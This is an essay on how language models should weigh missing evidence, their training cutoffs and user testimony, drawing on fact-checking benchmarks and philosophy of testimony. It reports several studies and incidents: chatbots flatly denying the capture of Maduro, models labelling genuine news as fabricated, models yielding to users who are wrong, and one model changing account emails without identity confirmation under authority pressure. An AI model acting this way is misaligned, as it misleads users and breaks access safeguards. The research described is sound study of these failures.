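As in the example from January 2026, the telescopes' failure to detect a teapot has a likelihood ratio of 1. We should still be nearly certain that there is no teapot, because teapots come from people and nobody is known to have sent one into space. That made the claim improbable before anyone looked. A claim can therefore be almost certainly false even when the lack of evidence doesn't count against it.

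People often use Russell's teapot to argue that whoever makes a claim has the burden of proof. A burden of proof determines who must supply evidence and what everyone else may do until then. Courts acquit a defendant when the evidence is too thin, without deciding that the defendant is innocent. A drug regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without concluding that it does not work. These rules depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so they don't establish how probable a claim is. They also apply to denials, so someone who asserts that an event did not happen needs either evidence or a good reason to think the event was improbable from the start.

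### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

People dismiss most rumours about public events without looking anything up. Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, asks when they are justified in doing so. Not having heard about an event is a reason to think it didn't happen only if there are sources that would find out about it and report it, they have had enough time to do so, and their reports normally reach the person drawing the conclusion.

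A Londoner who follows the news can reject a rumour that the prime minister resigned last week, because she would have heard about it. She can't reject it if the resignation supposedly happened ten minutes ago, or if she has spent the week in a cabin without a phone. She also can't reject a rumour that her cousin's neighbour has sold his car, since no newspaper covers that.

Suppose that, if the rumour were true, there would be a 99% chance that journalists had found out about the resignation, a 99% chance that they would then have published the story by now, and a 95% chance that a published story would have reached her. The chance that she would have heard is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.93, so the probability of silence is only about 0.07. If any of the three numbers were zero, the probability of silence would be 1, and silence would not be evidence against the rumour.

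For a language model without a search tool, the condition about time depends on the training cutoff, which models often get wrong. According to *LLMLagBench*, xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, although its knowledge of the news was good until late 2024. A model that underestimates its cutoff will miss some cases where a lack of evidence is a reason to call a claim false. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because the model will then deny that recent events happened.

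A model's knowledge doesn't always stop at a single date. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was less accurate about events after February 2023 and much less accurate about those after December 2024. It declined to answer 28.7% of questions about the earliest period, 46.8% about the middle one and 95.1% about the last. The explanation given with the benchmark is that Anthropic may have trained the model in phases. Another possible reason is that there has been less time for people to write about recent events. Either way, the model's failure to remember something from mid-2024 should count as weaker evidence that a claim is false than its failure to remember something from 2021.

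### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the supposed confusion on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture and said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

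*WIRED* described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism rejected this explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January, the Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search.

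Live searches are slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use an automated step to decide which questions need one. That step can go wrong. A Perplexity spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it. The Center called the failure to search a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date answers and users can't see how the system has routed their question.

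Marcus got correct answers when he retested ChatGPT on 5 January, a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, but he suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. If it had, the retest can't show how often ChatGPT would have searched on the morning of the attack. A patch within hours would still support the Center's main point, because it would mean that ChatGPT could answer correctly with its cutoff unchanged.

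The cutoff explains why the model had no information about the capture, and the missing search explains why it had nothing newer, but neither explains why it denied the capture. With a likelihood ratio of 1, the model should have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it could not tell. It could have added that countries rarely capture foreign presidents, which is a reason for doubt but hardly justifies saying "That didn't happen". Perplexity's answer even included the date that made its information irrelevant. As Columbia Journalism Review points out, a confident denial like this may also persuade users that accurate news reports misled them.

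### Do models mistake new events for invented ones?

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested whether models can recognise invented news from after their cutoffs. They used 195 sets of five passages, each with four genuine passages of market news from 2026 and one article invented by a language model. To make sure that the models knew nothing about the period, they first asked them about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. They then gave four models each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

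| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

The models called nearly 98% of the invented articles fabricated, but also about 46% of the genuine passages. A verdict of "fabricated" therefore only about doubles the odds that a passage is invented, which is the likelihood ratio in the last column. One passage in five was invented in this test, and about 65% of the passages that the models called fabricated were genuine. If only one in a hundred were invented, that figure would be about 98%. A verdict of "genuine" was much more informative, since the models gave it to 54.3% of the genuine passages and only 2.1% of the invented articles.

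When the researchers told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to the models' inability to check anything after their cutoffs, which makes genuine and invented news look alike. The 94% suggests that the models can detect some difference between the two, perhaps in writing style, and that they are also too ready to call a passage fabricated when they have nothing to compare it with. A useful further test would be to show them genuine passages from before their cutoffs. If they flagged far fewer of those, that would be good evidence that they treat unfamiliar events as invented.

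### Two opposite rules for fact-checkers

Designers of automated fact-checkers disagree about which verdict the system should give when its search finds no support for a claim.

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Each model started with an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and took later subjects from the links in its articles. Another model, gpt-4.1-nano, then extracted up to ten simple claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. A second test used pages from a list of reputable websites instead of Wikipedia.

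Under its instructions, the judging model must never call a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence only mentions that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the verdict is "insufficient". The model sometimes broke this rule. In 2.3% of the cases where it answered "refuted", its explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", and the software changed the verdict to "insufficient". A human reviewer checked 33 of the "insufficient" verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 93.9% of them.

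The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The number of links from Vannevar Bush roughly measures how obscure a subject is. The last column adds the refuted and insufficient claims, which would be the false rate if a lack of evidence always counted as refutation.

| Subjects | Share with usable evidence | Supported | Insufficient | Refuted | Refuted if silence refutes |
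| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample, Wikipedia | 56.7% | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| One link away, Wikipedia | 100% | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Three links away, Wikipedia | 84% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Six links away, Wikipedia | 51% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% | 44.0% |
| Not on Wikipedia, other websites | 71.8% | 57.6% | 41.8% | 0.6% | 42.4% |

Switching from Saeed and Razniewski's rule to the opposite one could raise the false rate in the random sample from 1.2% to 31.7%, without any change in what the model wrote. The false rate stays at 2% or below under their rule however obscure the subject, but under the opposite rule it would rise from 6% to 44% as subjects become more obscure, and gpt-5-mini would seem to invent far more when it writes about obscure subjects.

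Saeed and Razniewski go too far when they conclude that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and only seems to because the evidence is too limited to confirm its true claims. When people have written little about a subject, they are also less likely to have contradicted a false claim about it. If the individual verdicts are right, the actual share of false claims could be anywhere between the values in the last two columns. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the website, describes the unsettled claims more cautiously as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".

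In another example from the companion paper, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and did not settle the other six. Other websites supported five of those six. A checker who used only Wikipedia and treated a lack of evidence as refutation would have been wrong about at least those five.

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) chose nearly the opposite rule in *ClaimCheck*. Their system uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to search the web, summarise what it finds and choose a verdict. They instruct the model that if no credible source supports a claim, "it means the claim is Refuted". The verdict "Not Enough Evidence" is "a last-resort option only", for claims that are too vague or for which a thorough search finds nothing relevant. Both verdicts apply when a thorough search finds nothing, because then no credible source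 supports the claim either.

The system was correct on 76.4% of 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In that set, 61.0% of the claims are refuted, 24.4% are supported, 7.6% have conflicting evidence, and only 7.0% are marked as lacking enough evidence. A program that called every claim refuted would score 61.0%. Choosing "refuted" over "not enough evidence" in doubtful cases is therefore likely to raise the score, whether or not the rule is sound. Putta and colleagues did not test the system without the rule, so its contribution to the score is unknown.

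For these tests, the researchers allowed the system to use only documents published before the date of each claim, so that it could not find the professional fact-check. This precaution is sensible, but under the rule, the system would have to call an accurate report of something that happened that morning refuted, because no earlier sources would support it. ChatGPT made much the same mistake with the capture of Maduro.

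### When is each rule right?

Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of claims that each system has to judge. Among the AVeriTeC claims with a clear verdict, the odds of truth are 24.4 to 61.0, or 0.4 to 1. Among the settled claims in gpt-5-mini's articles, they are 68.4 to 1.2, or 57 to 1. Suppose that a certain silence is three times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. It lowers the odds for an AVeriTeC claim to 0.13 to 1, which is a probability of about 12%. For a claim by gpt-5-mini, it lowers them to 19 to 1, or 95%. The same silence makes "probably false" a reasonable verdict on one claim and "probably true" a reasonable verdict on the other. (The 57 to 1 is probably too generous as a starting point, because sources are less likely to contradict a false claim than to confirm a true one.)

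Whether a missing mention counts against a claim also depends on what the source would be expected to include. LLMpedia's rule is right for small details, obscure subjects, recent events, and any case where the evidence is a single short article. It gives the wrong answer for a claim like "Vannevar Bush won a Nobel Prize". His Wikipedia biography would certainly mention a Nobel Prize, so its absence there is enough to reject the claim, but the rule requires a verdict of "insufficient". Complete lists are an even clearer exception, since anyone missing from the official list of laureates did not win.

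ClaimCheck's rule works when a claim would have made news, journalists have had time to report it, and the system has searched properly. If a viral post claims that a famous actor died last month and no newspaper has reported it, the post is false. The rule fails for the founding date of a village school, a private conversation between two ministers, or anything that happened an hour ago. The rule also needs a better search than the one in ClaimCheck's public demonstration, which looks at only the top three results for each query.

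Neither set of instructions requires the model to estimate how likely the source would be to mention the claim if it were true. Adding this step would let a fact-checker reject the claim about the Nobel Prize and leave the one about the school undecided, though the model could misjudge what a source would cover. When nobody can estimate this likelihood, people can still use a burden of proof to decide what to do. An encyclopedia editor who finds no source for the school's founding date can delete the sentence without claiming that the date is wrong.

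## When is it reasonable to believe a claim that one cannot check?

If a user says she had a headache last night, a chatbot has only her word for it, because a search would find no evidence whether or not she had one. The chatbot needs a way to decide whether her word is enough. People face the same problem constantly, because they learn most of their history, science and gossip from others. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what other people report.

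Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable before believing her. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think so. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a defeater, which is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. For example, the speaker may have lied about the subject before, or a better source may contradict her. Both schools agree that a hearer shouldn't believe a speaker when there is a defeater that nothing outweighs.

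### Reductionism

The main argument for reductionism is about gullibility.

1. Suppose that hearers need no reasons for trusting a speaker.
2. Then a reader who knows nothing about an anonymous blogger, good or bad, can justifiably believe whatever the blogger writes.
3. But believing the blogger would be irresponsible, so it isn't justified.
4. So hearers do need reasons.

Global reductionists require evidence that testimony is reliable in general, and that evidence can't ultimately rest on more testimony. This is a serious problem for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, someone who checks Alice's claim by asking Bill needs to know that Bill is reliable, and asking Carly about Bill raises the same question about Carly. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of claims about medicine and history in person. Asking how reliable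 testimony is in general is also odd, since people are excellent sources on which music they like and often poor ones on politics.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the global project is hopeless, because infants acquire language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. She defends local reductionism, which requires only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim when the claim would be true if she asserted it. The evidence has to be about the speaker. Someone who already knows it rained can be sure that Anna's statement "it rained" is true, but Anna's word adds nothing.

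Critics reply that hearers often have too little evidence even for this. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing his answer, although she knows almost nothing about him. Three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents, even though they have had no chance to check how accurate their parents usually are. Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement. Reductionists can reply that the tourist has evidence from context, because people usually know their own streets and gain nothing by misdirecting visitors. This is a good answer, but she probably learned some of those facts from other people, and a strict reductionist can't let her rely on facts learned that way.

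Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, raises a different objection to Fricker's requirement that hearers monitor speakers for trustworthiness. He argues from research on lie detection that hearers who do this form beliefs no more reliably than hearers who trust blindly.

### Non-reductionism

Reid believed that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) quotes a modern version of this view by Tyler Burge. He holds that we may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to.

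In support of this view, C. A. J. Coady argues that words could not have kept a shared meaning if most statements were false. Children learn the word "rain", for example, because people mostly say "it's raining" when it is. The existence of a common language is therefore a reason to trust what people say. But a language can survive a great deal of lying about particular subjects, so the fact that most statements are true gives a buyer little reason to believe a car dealer about the gearbox.

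Fricker sets out another argument in order to attack it.

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer generally can't get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts step 1 and denies step 2. A hearer who has often checked a colleague's statements about train times has independent evidence about the next such statement. Fricker calls this only half of a refutation, since the right to trust might have other support, such as the argument from language.

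The usual objection to non-reductionism is again that it permits gullibility. In an extreme case from Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, so non-reductionism allows her to believe it, which seems absurd. Some non-reductionists reply that a hearer must also watch for defeaters. This answers the case of the blogger, because an attentive reader knows how often anonymous bloggers are wrong. It doesn't answer the notebook case, because paying attention wouldn't tell the finder whether aliens write fiction.

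### Does the speaker have to believe the claim?

Many philosophers have thought that a hearer can't learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to fourth-graders. Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, as the textbooks say, but she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can apparently still learn it from her. On Lackey's account, whether a hearer can learn from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, and Stella's are.

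A speaker's knowledge isn't enough to give the listener knowledge, either. In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin says, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. Quinn would have believed a lie just as readily, so it is hard to call his belief knowledge.

Lackey therefore requires the speaker to be a reliable reporter and the hearer to have enough independent reason that trusting her is not irrational. The requirement on the hearer is weaker than Fricker's. On this view, the tourist can reasonably believe the stranger, but the finder of the notebook cannot reasonably believe the aliens. Philosophers still dispute whether hybrid views like this one escape all the old objections.

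### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues ask how people actually decide what to accept. They propose that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation from others. Some of these assess the source, who has to be competent (she knows the answer) and benevolent (she intends to share it). Others compare the content with what the hearer already believes. If Lucy says that Gil is 22 and you thought he was a doctor, you have to give up either your trust in Lucy or your belief about Gil's job, since hardly anyone qualifies that young.

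"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) compares trusting what others say to walking through a crowd. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they loosely monitor where everyone is going and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Similarly, a hearer can trust most speakers while staying alert to signs that one is mistaken or dishonest.

Whether people automatically accept a statement seems to depend on whether it would matter if the statement were false. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, volunteers read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by the signal "true" or "false". When Gilbert distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggested that people accept statements automatically and reject them only afterwards. But it makes no difference to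 anyone if a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, answers Michaelian's criticisms of this account by arguing that testimony is reliable largely because liars risk being found out. If so, blind trust may work well for one hearer only because others are checking. Sperber and colleagues had already accepted that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. But weighing the speaker's knowledge, her motives and the plausibility of her story is a different skill, so their failure there is little evidence about how well they do this.

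### The headache and the job

The two schools agree about most ordinary statements but disagree when the hearer has very little information or the speaker would gain from lying. In this example, the stranger is a pharmacist.

| Claim to a chatbot | Local reductionist | Non-reductionist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I had a headache last night", from a user asking about sleep | Believe it, because people know about their own headaches and this user gains nothing by lying | Believe it, because there is no defeater |
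| "I had a headache last night", from an employee who needs an excuse for missing work | Suspend judgement without some record of the employee's honesty | Believe it, unless the motive is strong enough to be a defeater |
| "I'm a pharmacist", from a stranger making small talk | Believe it, with a little less confidence | Believe it |
| "I'm a pharmacist", from a stranger asking which dose of a drug is lethal | Suspend judgement until there is independent evidence | Suspend judgement if the motive to lie is a defeater, otherwise believe it |

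An employer or a professional register could confirm the job, but not the headache, although a chatbot usually can't check the job during a conversation.

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive to lie matters. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask a chatbot about lethal doses are pharmacists, and that all of them say so. If nobody gained anything by lying, perhaps one in 10,000 of the others would also claim to be a pharmacist. The claim would then multiply the odds that the person is a pharmacist by 10,000, from 1:99 to about 101:1, and the chatbot could be 99% sure. If the claim gets people an answer they would otherwise be refused, and 2% of the others make it falsely, it multiplies the odds by only 50, and the probability that the person is a pharmacist is about 34%.

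Sperber's point about being found out applies here. Someone who lies about her job to a neighbour may lose her reputation, but someone who lies to a chatbot usually risks nothing. Chatbots should therefore be slower than neighbours to believe claims that give users access to something otherwise withheld. They have no such reason to doubt a user who mentions a headache when asking for advice on sleep, and being wrong about the headache would do little harm.

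### Do models accept what users say about their own beliefs?

Someone who says "I believe that Riga is in Estonia" is wrong about Riga but almost certainly right about what she believes. On both philosophical views, a hearer should normally accept that she has this belief but reject the belief itself.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models distinguish the two. The benchmark's 13,000 questions cover 13 tasks. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true. Others attribute the statement to the user ("I believe that...") or to a third person ("Mary believes that...") and test whether the model acknowledges the belief, which it should do whether the statement is true or false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*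 in November 2025, reports results for 24 models. The averages below are from Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), in which "newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and those released after it.

| | Newer models | Older models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
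| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

When users stated a belief in the first person, GPT-4o acknowledged that they held it 98.2% of the time if the belief was true and 64.4% of the time if it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the false belief.

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary, so they can evidently tell a belief from a fact. A more likely explanation is that they have learned to correct the person they are talking to, and do so even when the question is about something else. One could say that a correction is what the user needs. But "Yes, you believe that, though Riga is in Latvia" supplies the correction and also answers the question. A doctor who asks a model to summarise what a patient believes needs the false beliefs in the summary.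 (The models named here are now well behind the best, so the size of the gap today is an open question.)

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked at how hedged wording changes a model's verdict on a false claim. They took false statements about the climate that three small models had correctly called false and reworded them with phrases such as "may", "if" or "it is believed that". The models stopped calling about a quarter of the reworded statements false. For wordings about belief, the figure was nearly half. Some of those changes are correct, since "some people believe the Earth is flat" is true. But a fact-checker that looks only at the whole sentence would let a rumour through as soon as someone put "people believe" in front of it.

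### When do models contradict a user?

A model may leave a false statement uncorrected even when it can identify the statement as false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In one condition, the user asked whether the statement was true. In another, a student asked for search terms or study materials about it, sometimes attributing it to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet. In a third, a professor asked for academic papers about it.

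The models pushed back less when users asked for materials than when they asked for a verdict, though the gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. They also pushed back less on statements from a textbook than on the same statements from a friend. Of the replies to requests for materials, 65.3% contained some pushback, and 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

Some deference to textbooks is reasonable because they are more reliable than friends. A model that is unsure of its answer should become less sure when a textbook disagrees. But the model has only the student's word for what the textbook says, and students misread books. A good reply would tell the student that the statement looks wrong and suggest checking the page. The textbook's reliability can justify a softer tone, but the model should still mention an error that it would point out if asked.

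A softer tone can also make a correction less effective. In a study of 300 online volunteers, English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, both figures were below 29%. Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only when the reply began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly. The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, of which two or three contained the pushback, so many readers may have missed it.

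One partial remedy, from *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026), is to start the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This increased pushback in the tests for *Pushback in a Haystack*, in some cases to the level models reached when users asked for a verdict, but it also caused some models to object to true statements.

Objecting more often is therefore not the same as being more vigilant. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the difference. They challenged seven models on questions that each model consistently got right, where the user pushed for a wrong answer, and on questions it consistently got wrong, where the user pushed for the right one. If H is the share of right users that a model gives in to and F is the share of wrong ones, its ability to discriminate is

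d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A model that gives in to everyone scores about 0, and so does one that gives in to nobody.

The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. More forceful wording made little difference, but naming a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have done better.

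Telling the models to change an answer only for reasons that hold up when re-examined mostly made them less likely to change their answers, whether or not the user was right. With this instruction, Llama gave in to 11% of users who claimed authority but were wrong, down from 97%, and to only 38% of those who were right, down from 99%.

Basta and colleagues also had seven models act as customer-service agents who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made or claimed to make a change without confirmation. Ministral 3B made or claimed to make one in 36% of the unconfirmed conversations in which the user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. A clear rule seems to protect most models even when they are poor judges of whom to believe. Users' motives are harder to turn into a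 rule. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) found that models are somewhat sensitive to speakers' motives but apply this sensitivity less well in realistic settings.

### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

A chatbot's user is also a hearer, and often can't check what she reads. Philosophers developed most theories of testimony with human speakers in mind, and those theories have different implications for a chatbot.

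Richard Moran and others defend the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells someone something invites trust and vouches for the claim. The speaker must intend the hearer to gain a reason for belief by recognising that intention. If language models have no such intentions, which is disputed, their output is not testimony in this sense, and nobody has vouched for it. Lackey objects to the assurance view with an example in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn eavesdrops. The friend has given Evelyn no assurance, but her belief seems just as well justified as yours. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's user could learn from an answer that nobody has vouched for.

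If speakers can pass on only what they know, whether people can gain knowledge from a model's statements depends on whether the model knows anything. Lackey's account avoids that question. Like Stella, a model that has learned from biology textbooks can produce reliable statements about human evolution whether or not it believes them. A reductionist can also avoid the question by treating the chatbot like a thermometer and asking how often it has been right.

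Burge's principle is harder to apply, because it covers whatever someone presents as true. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) points out that system prompts, conventions of tone and refusal policies help determine whether a model's output reads as advice, evidence or neutral description. If the principle applied to chatbots, a company could give its users a right to believe its chatbot by making it sound more assertive, which can't be correct. A non-reductionist can answer that users already have defeaters, since they know that chatbots invent facts and get recent events wrong.

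Lackey's account with Fricker's local requirement seems the best fit for chatbots. Users can learn from a model if its statements on the subject are reliable and the users have some independent evidence of that reliability. The evidence has to be specific to the subject, because a model that is always right about capital cities may still give a made-up founding date for a village school. A confident tone doesn't count as evidence, since some models sound more confident when they are wrong.

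## How do fact-checking datasets mark claims that the evidence cannot settle?

Datasets for training and testing fact-checking systems use the label "unverifiable" for a sentence that cannot be checked, such as "Chocolate is better than vanilla", so there is no need to search for evidence. If a search has been done and the evidence does not settle the claim, the label is "not enough information" (NEI), which is a verdict on the claim and that evidence together.

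### Is the sentence checkable?

In 2014, Joonsuk Park and Claire Cardie labelled 9,476 sentences and clauses from public comments on proposed US regulations. They called a proposition unverifiable if no objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and they divided the verifiable ones by whether they described the writer's own experience. They wanted to know what support a commenter should supply for each type: a reason for an unverifiable opinion, evidence for a general factual claim, and optional evidence for personal experience.

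ClaimBuster, a system for finding claims in US presidential debates, also uses three labels: non-factual, factual but unimportant ("Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant"), and factual and worth checking ("He voted against the first Gulf War"). These labels suit journalists, who need a list of claims to work on, but none fits a very important claim that nobody can check.

Ni and colleagues label only whether a claim can be checked, not whether it is important, partly because importance depends on the audience. A climate scientist may see no need to check that human-caused climate change is a severe threat, while someone who distrusts climate models may want to check exactly that. Importance also changes over time, so a system trained on what mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic may miss the claims that matter in the next crisis. They also keep factual claims that a speaker presents as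 opinions. An earlier dataset excluded every opinion, which would remove "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" but keep "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", even though the false claim can do as much harm in either form.

The schemes differ most in how they treat personal experience. Here is how each would label the sentence about lunch. Only ClaimBuster's label was actually assigned; the others are inferred from the schemes' definitions.

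| Scheme | Labels | "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Park and Cardie | Unverifiable; verifiable from experience; otherwise verifiable | Verifiable from experience |
| ClaimBuster | Non-factual; unimportant; worth checking | Unimportant |
| Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga | Verifiable; not verifiable | Not verifiable, as a personal experience |
| Ni and colleagues | Factual claim; not a factual claim | Doubtful, since it names neither the diners nor the restaurant |

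All four answers are defensible because the waiter could settle the claim but a newspaper reader couldn't, and none of the schemes requires specifying who would do the checking.

Experts often disagree even when they use the same definition, with kappas of 0.69 for speeches and 0.58 for tweets. To save the experts' time, Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each sentence in three ways: directly, after separating the facts from the opinions, and after arguing both sides. The model's labels were more accurate than an individual expert's when all three answers agreed but less accurate when they didn't, so the researchers left the sentences with conflicting answers to people. This cut the experts' time roughly in half.

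High scores at this stage can come from how researchers collect their examples. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga describe a 2020 study that took its checkable claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia, and its non-claims from uncited Wikipedia sentences. A small language model separated the two groups with an F1 of 98%. (Like macro F1, F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, but for a single label.) But crowd workers wrote FEVER's claims, so the model may only have learned to tell their short sentences from an encyclopedia's. Many uncited Wikipedia sentences are also checkable.

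### Does it help to look up the names first?

Sometimes a sentence alone doesn't give enough information to decide whether its claim is checkable. Someone who has never heard of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* might take "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" for a claim about two scientists. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) therefore moves part of the search for evidence to the first stage. Its program picks out the names in a claim, finds a Wikipedia article for each, and has a language model summarise the articles in about 150 words. A classifier then uses the claim and the summary to label the claim as checkable or not.

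They tested this on tweets about COVID-19 and on the governors' speeches from AFaCTA. F1 improved in 14 of 20 comparisons when GPT-4o wrote the summaries. The gains were more consistent for tweets, perhaps because the program found a name in 92% of tweets but only 38% of speech sentences. The accuracy of one model, Mistral, rose by twelve points on tweets but fell by more than three on speeches.

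The overall scores hide a difference between models. The test set contained 251 tweets, of which 149 were checkable.

| Model and input | Checkable tweets it recognised | Uncheckable tweets it called checkable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, tweet only | 126 of 149 | 71 of 102 |
| Llama 3, tweet and background | 142 of 149 | 86 of 102 |
| RoBERTa, tweet only | 136 of 149 | 63 of 102 |
| RoBERTa, tweet and background | 131 of 149 | 48 of 102 |

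Llama 3 made 94 errors without the background and 93 with it. With the extra information, it labelled more claims checkable but barely improved at telling the two groups apart. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, labelled fewer claims checkable and made ten fewer errors. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' architectures. That may be right, but they analysed the errors of only one model of each type, and the two models read summaries by different writers.

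Background information can mislead even when it is accurate. For the tweet "Alaska made history this year", the program supplied accurate facts about Alaska's geography, but the tweet was still too vague to check. When three people rated a sample of the summaries from 1 to 3, GPT-4o's averaged 2.93 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether the claim was checkable. Looking up names can expose an invented city like Staakess, but it can't show that a claim is vague, a value judgement or a private matter. A model that treats a Wikipedia article as a sign that a claim can be checked will get many such claims wrong.

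### Not enough information for what?

At the second stage, the verdict depends on the evidence as well as the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is spread across three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A checker with all three passages should answer "supported", but a checker with only two should answer "not enough information", even though the claim is just as true.

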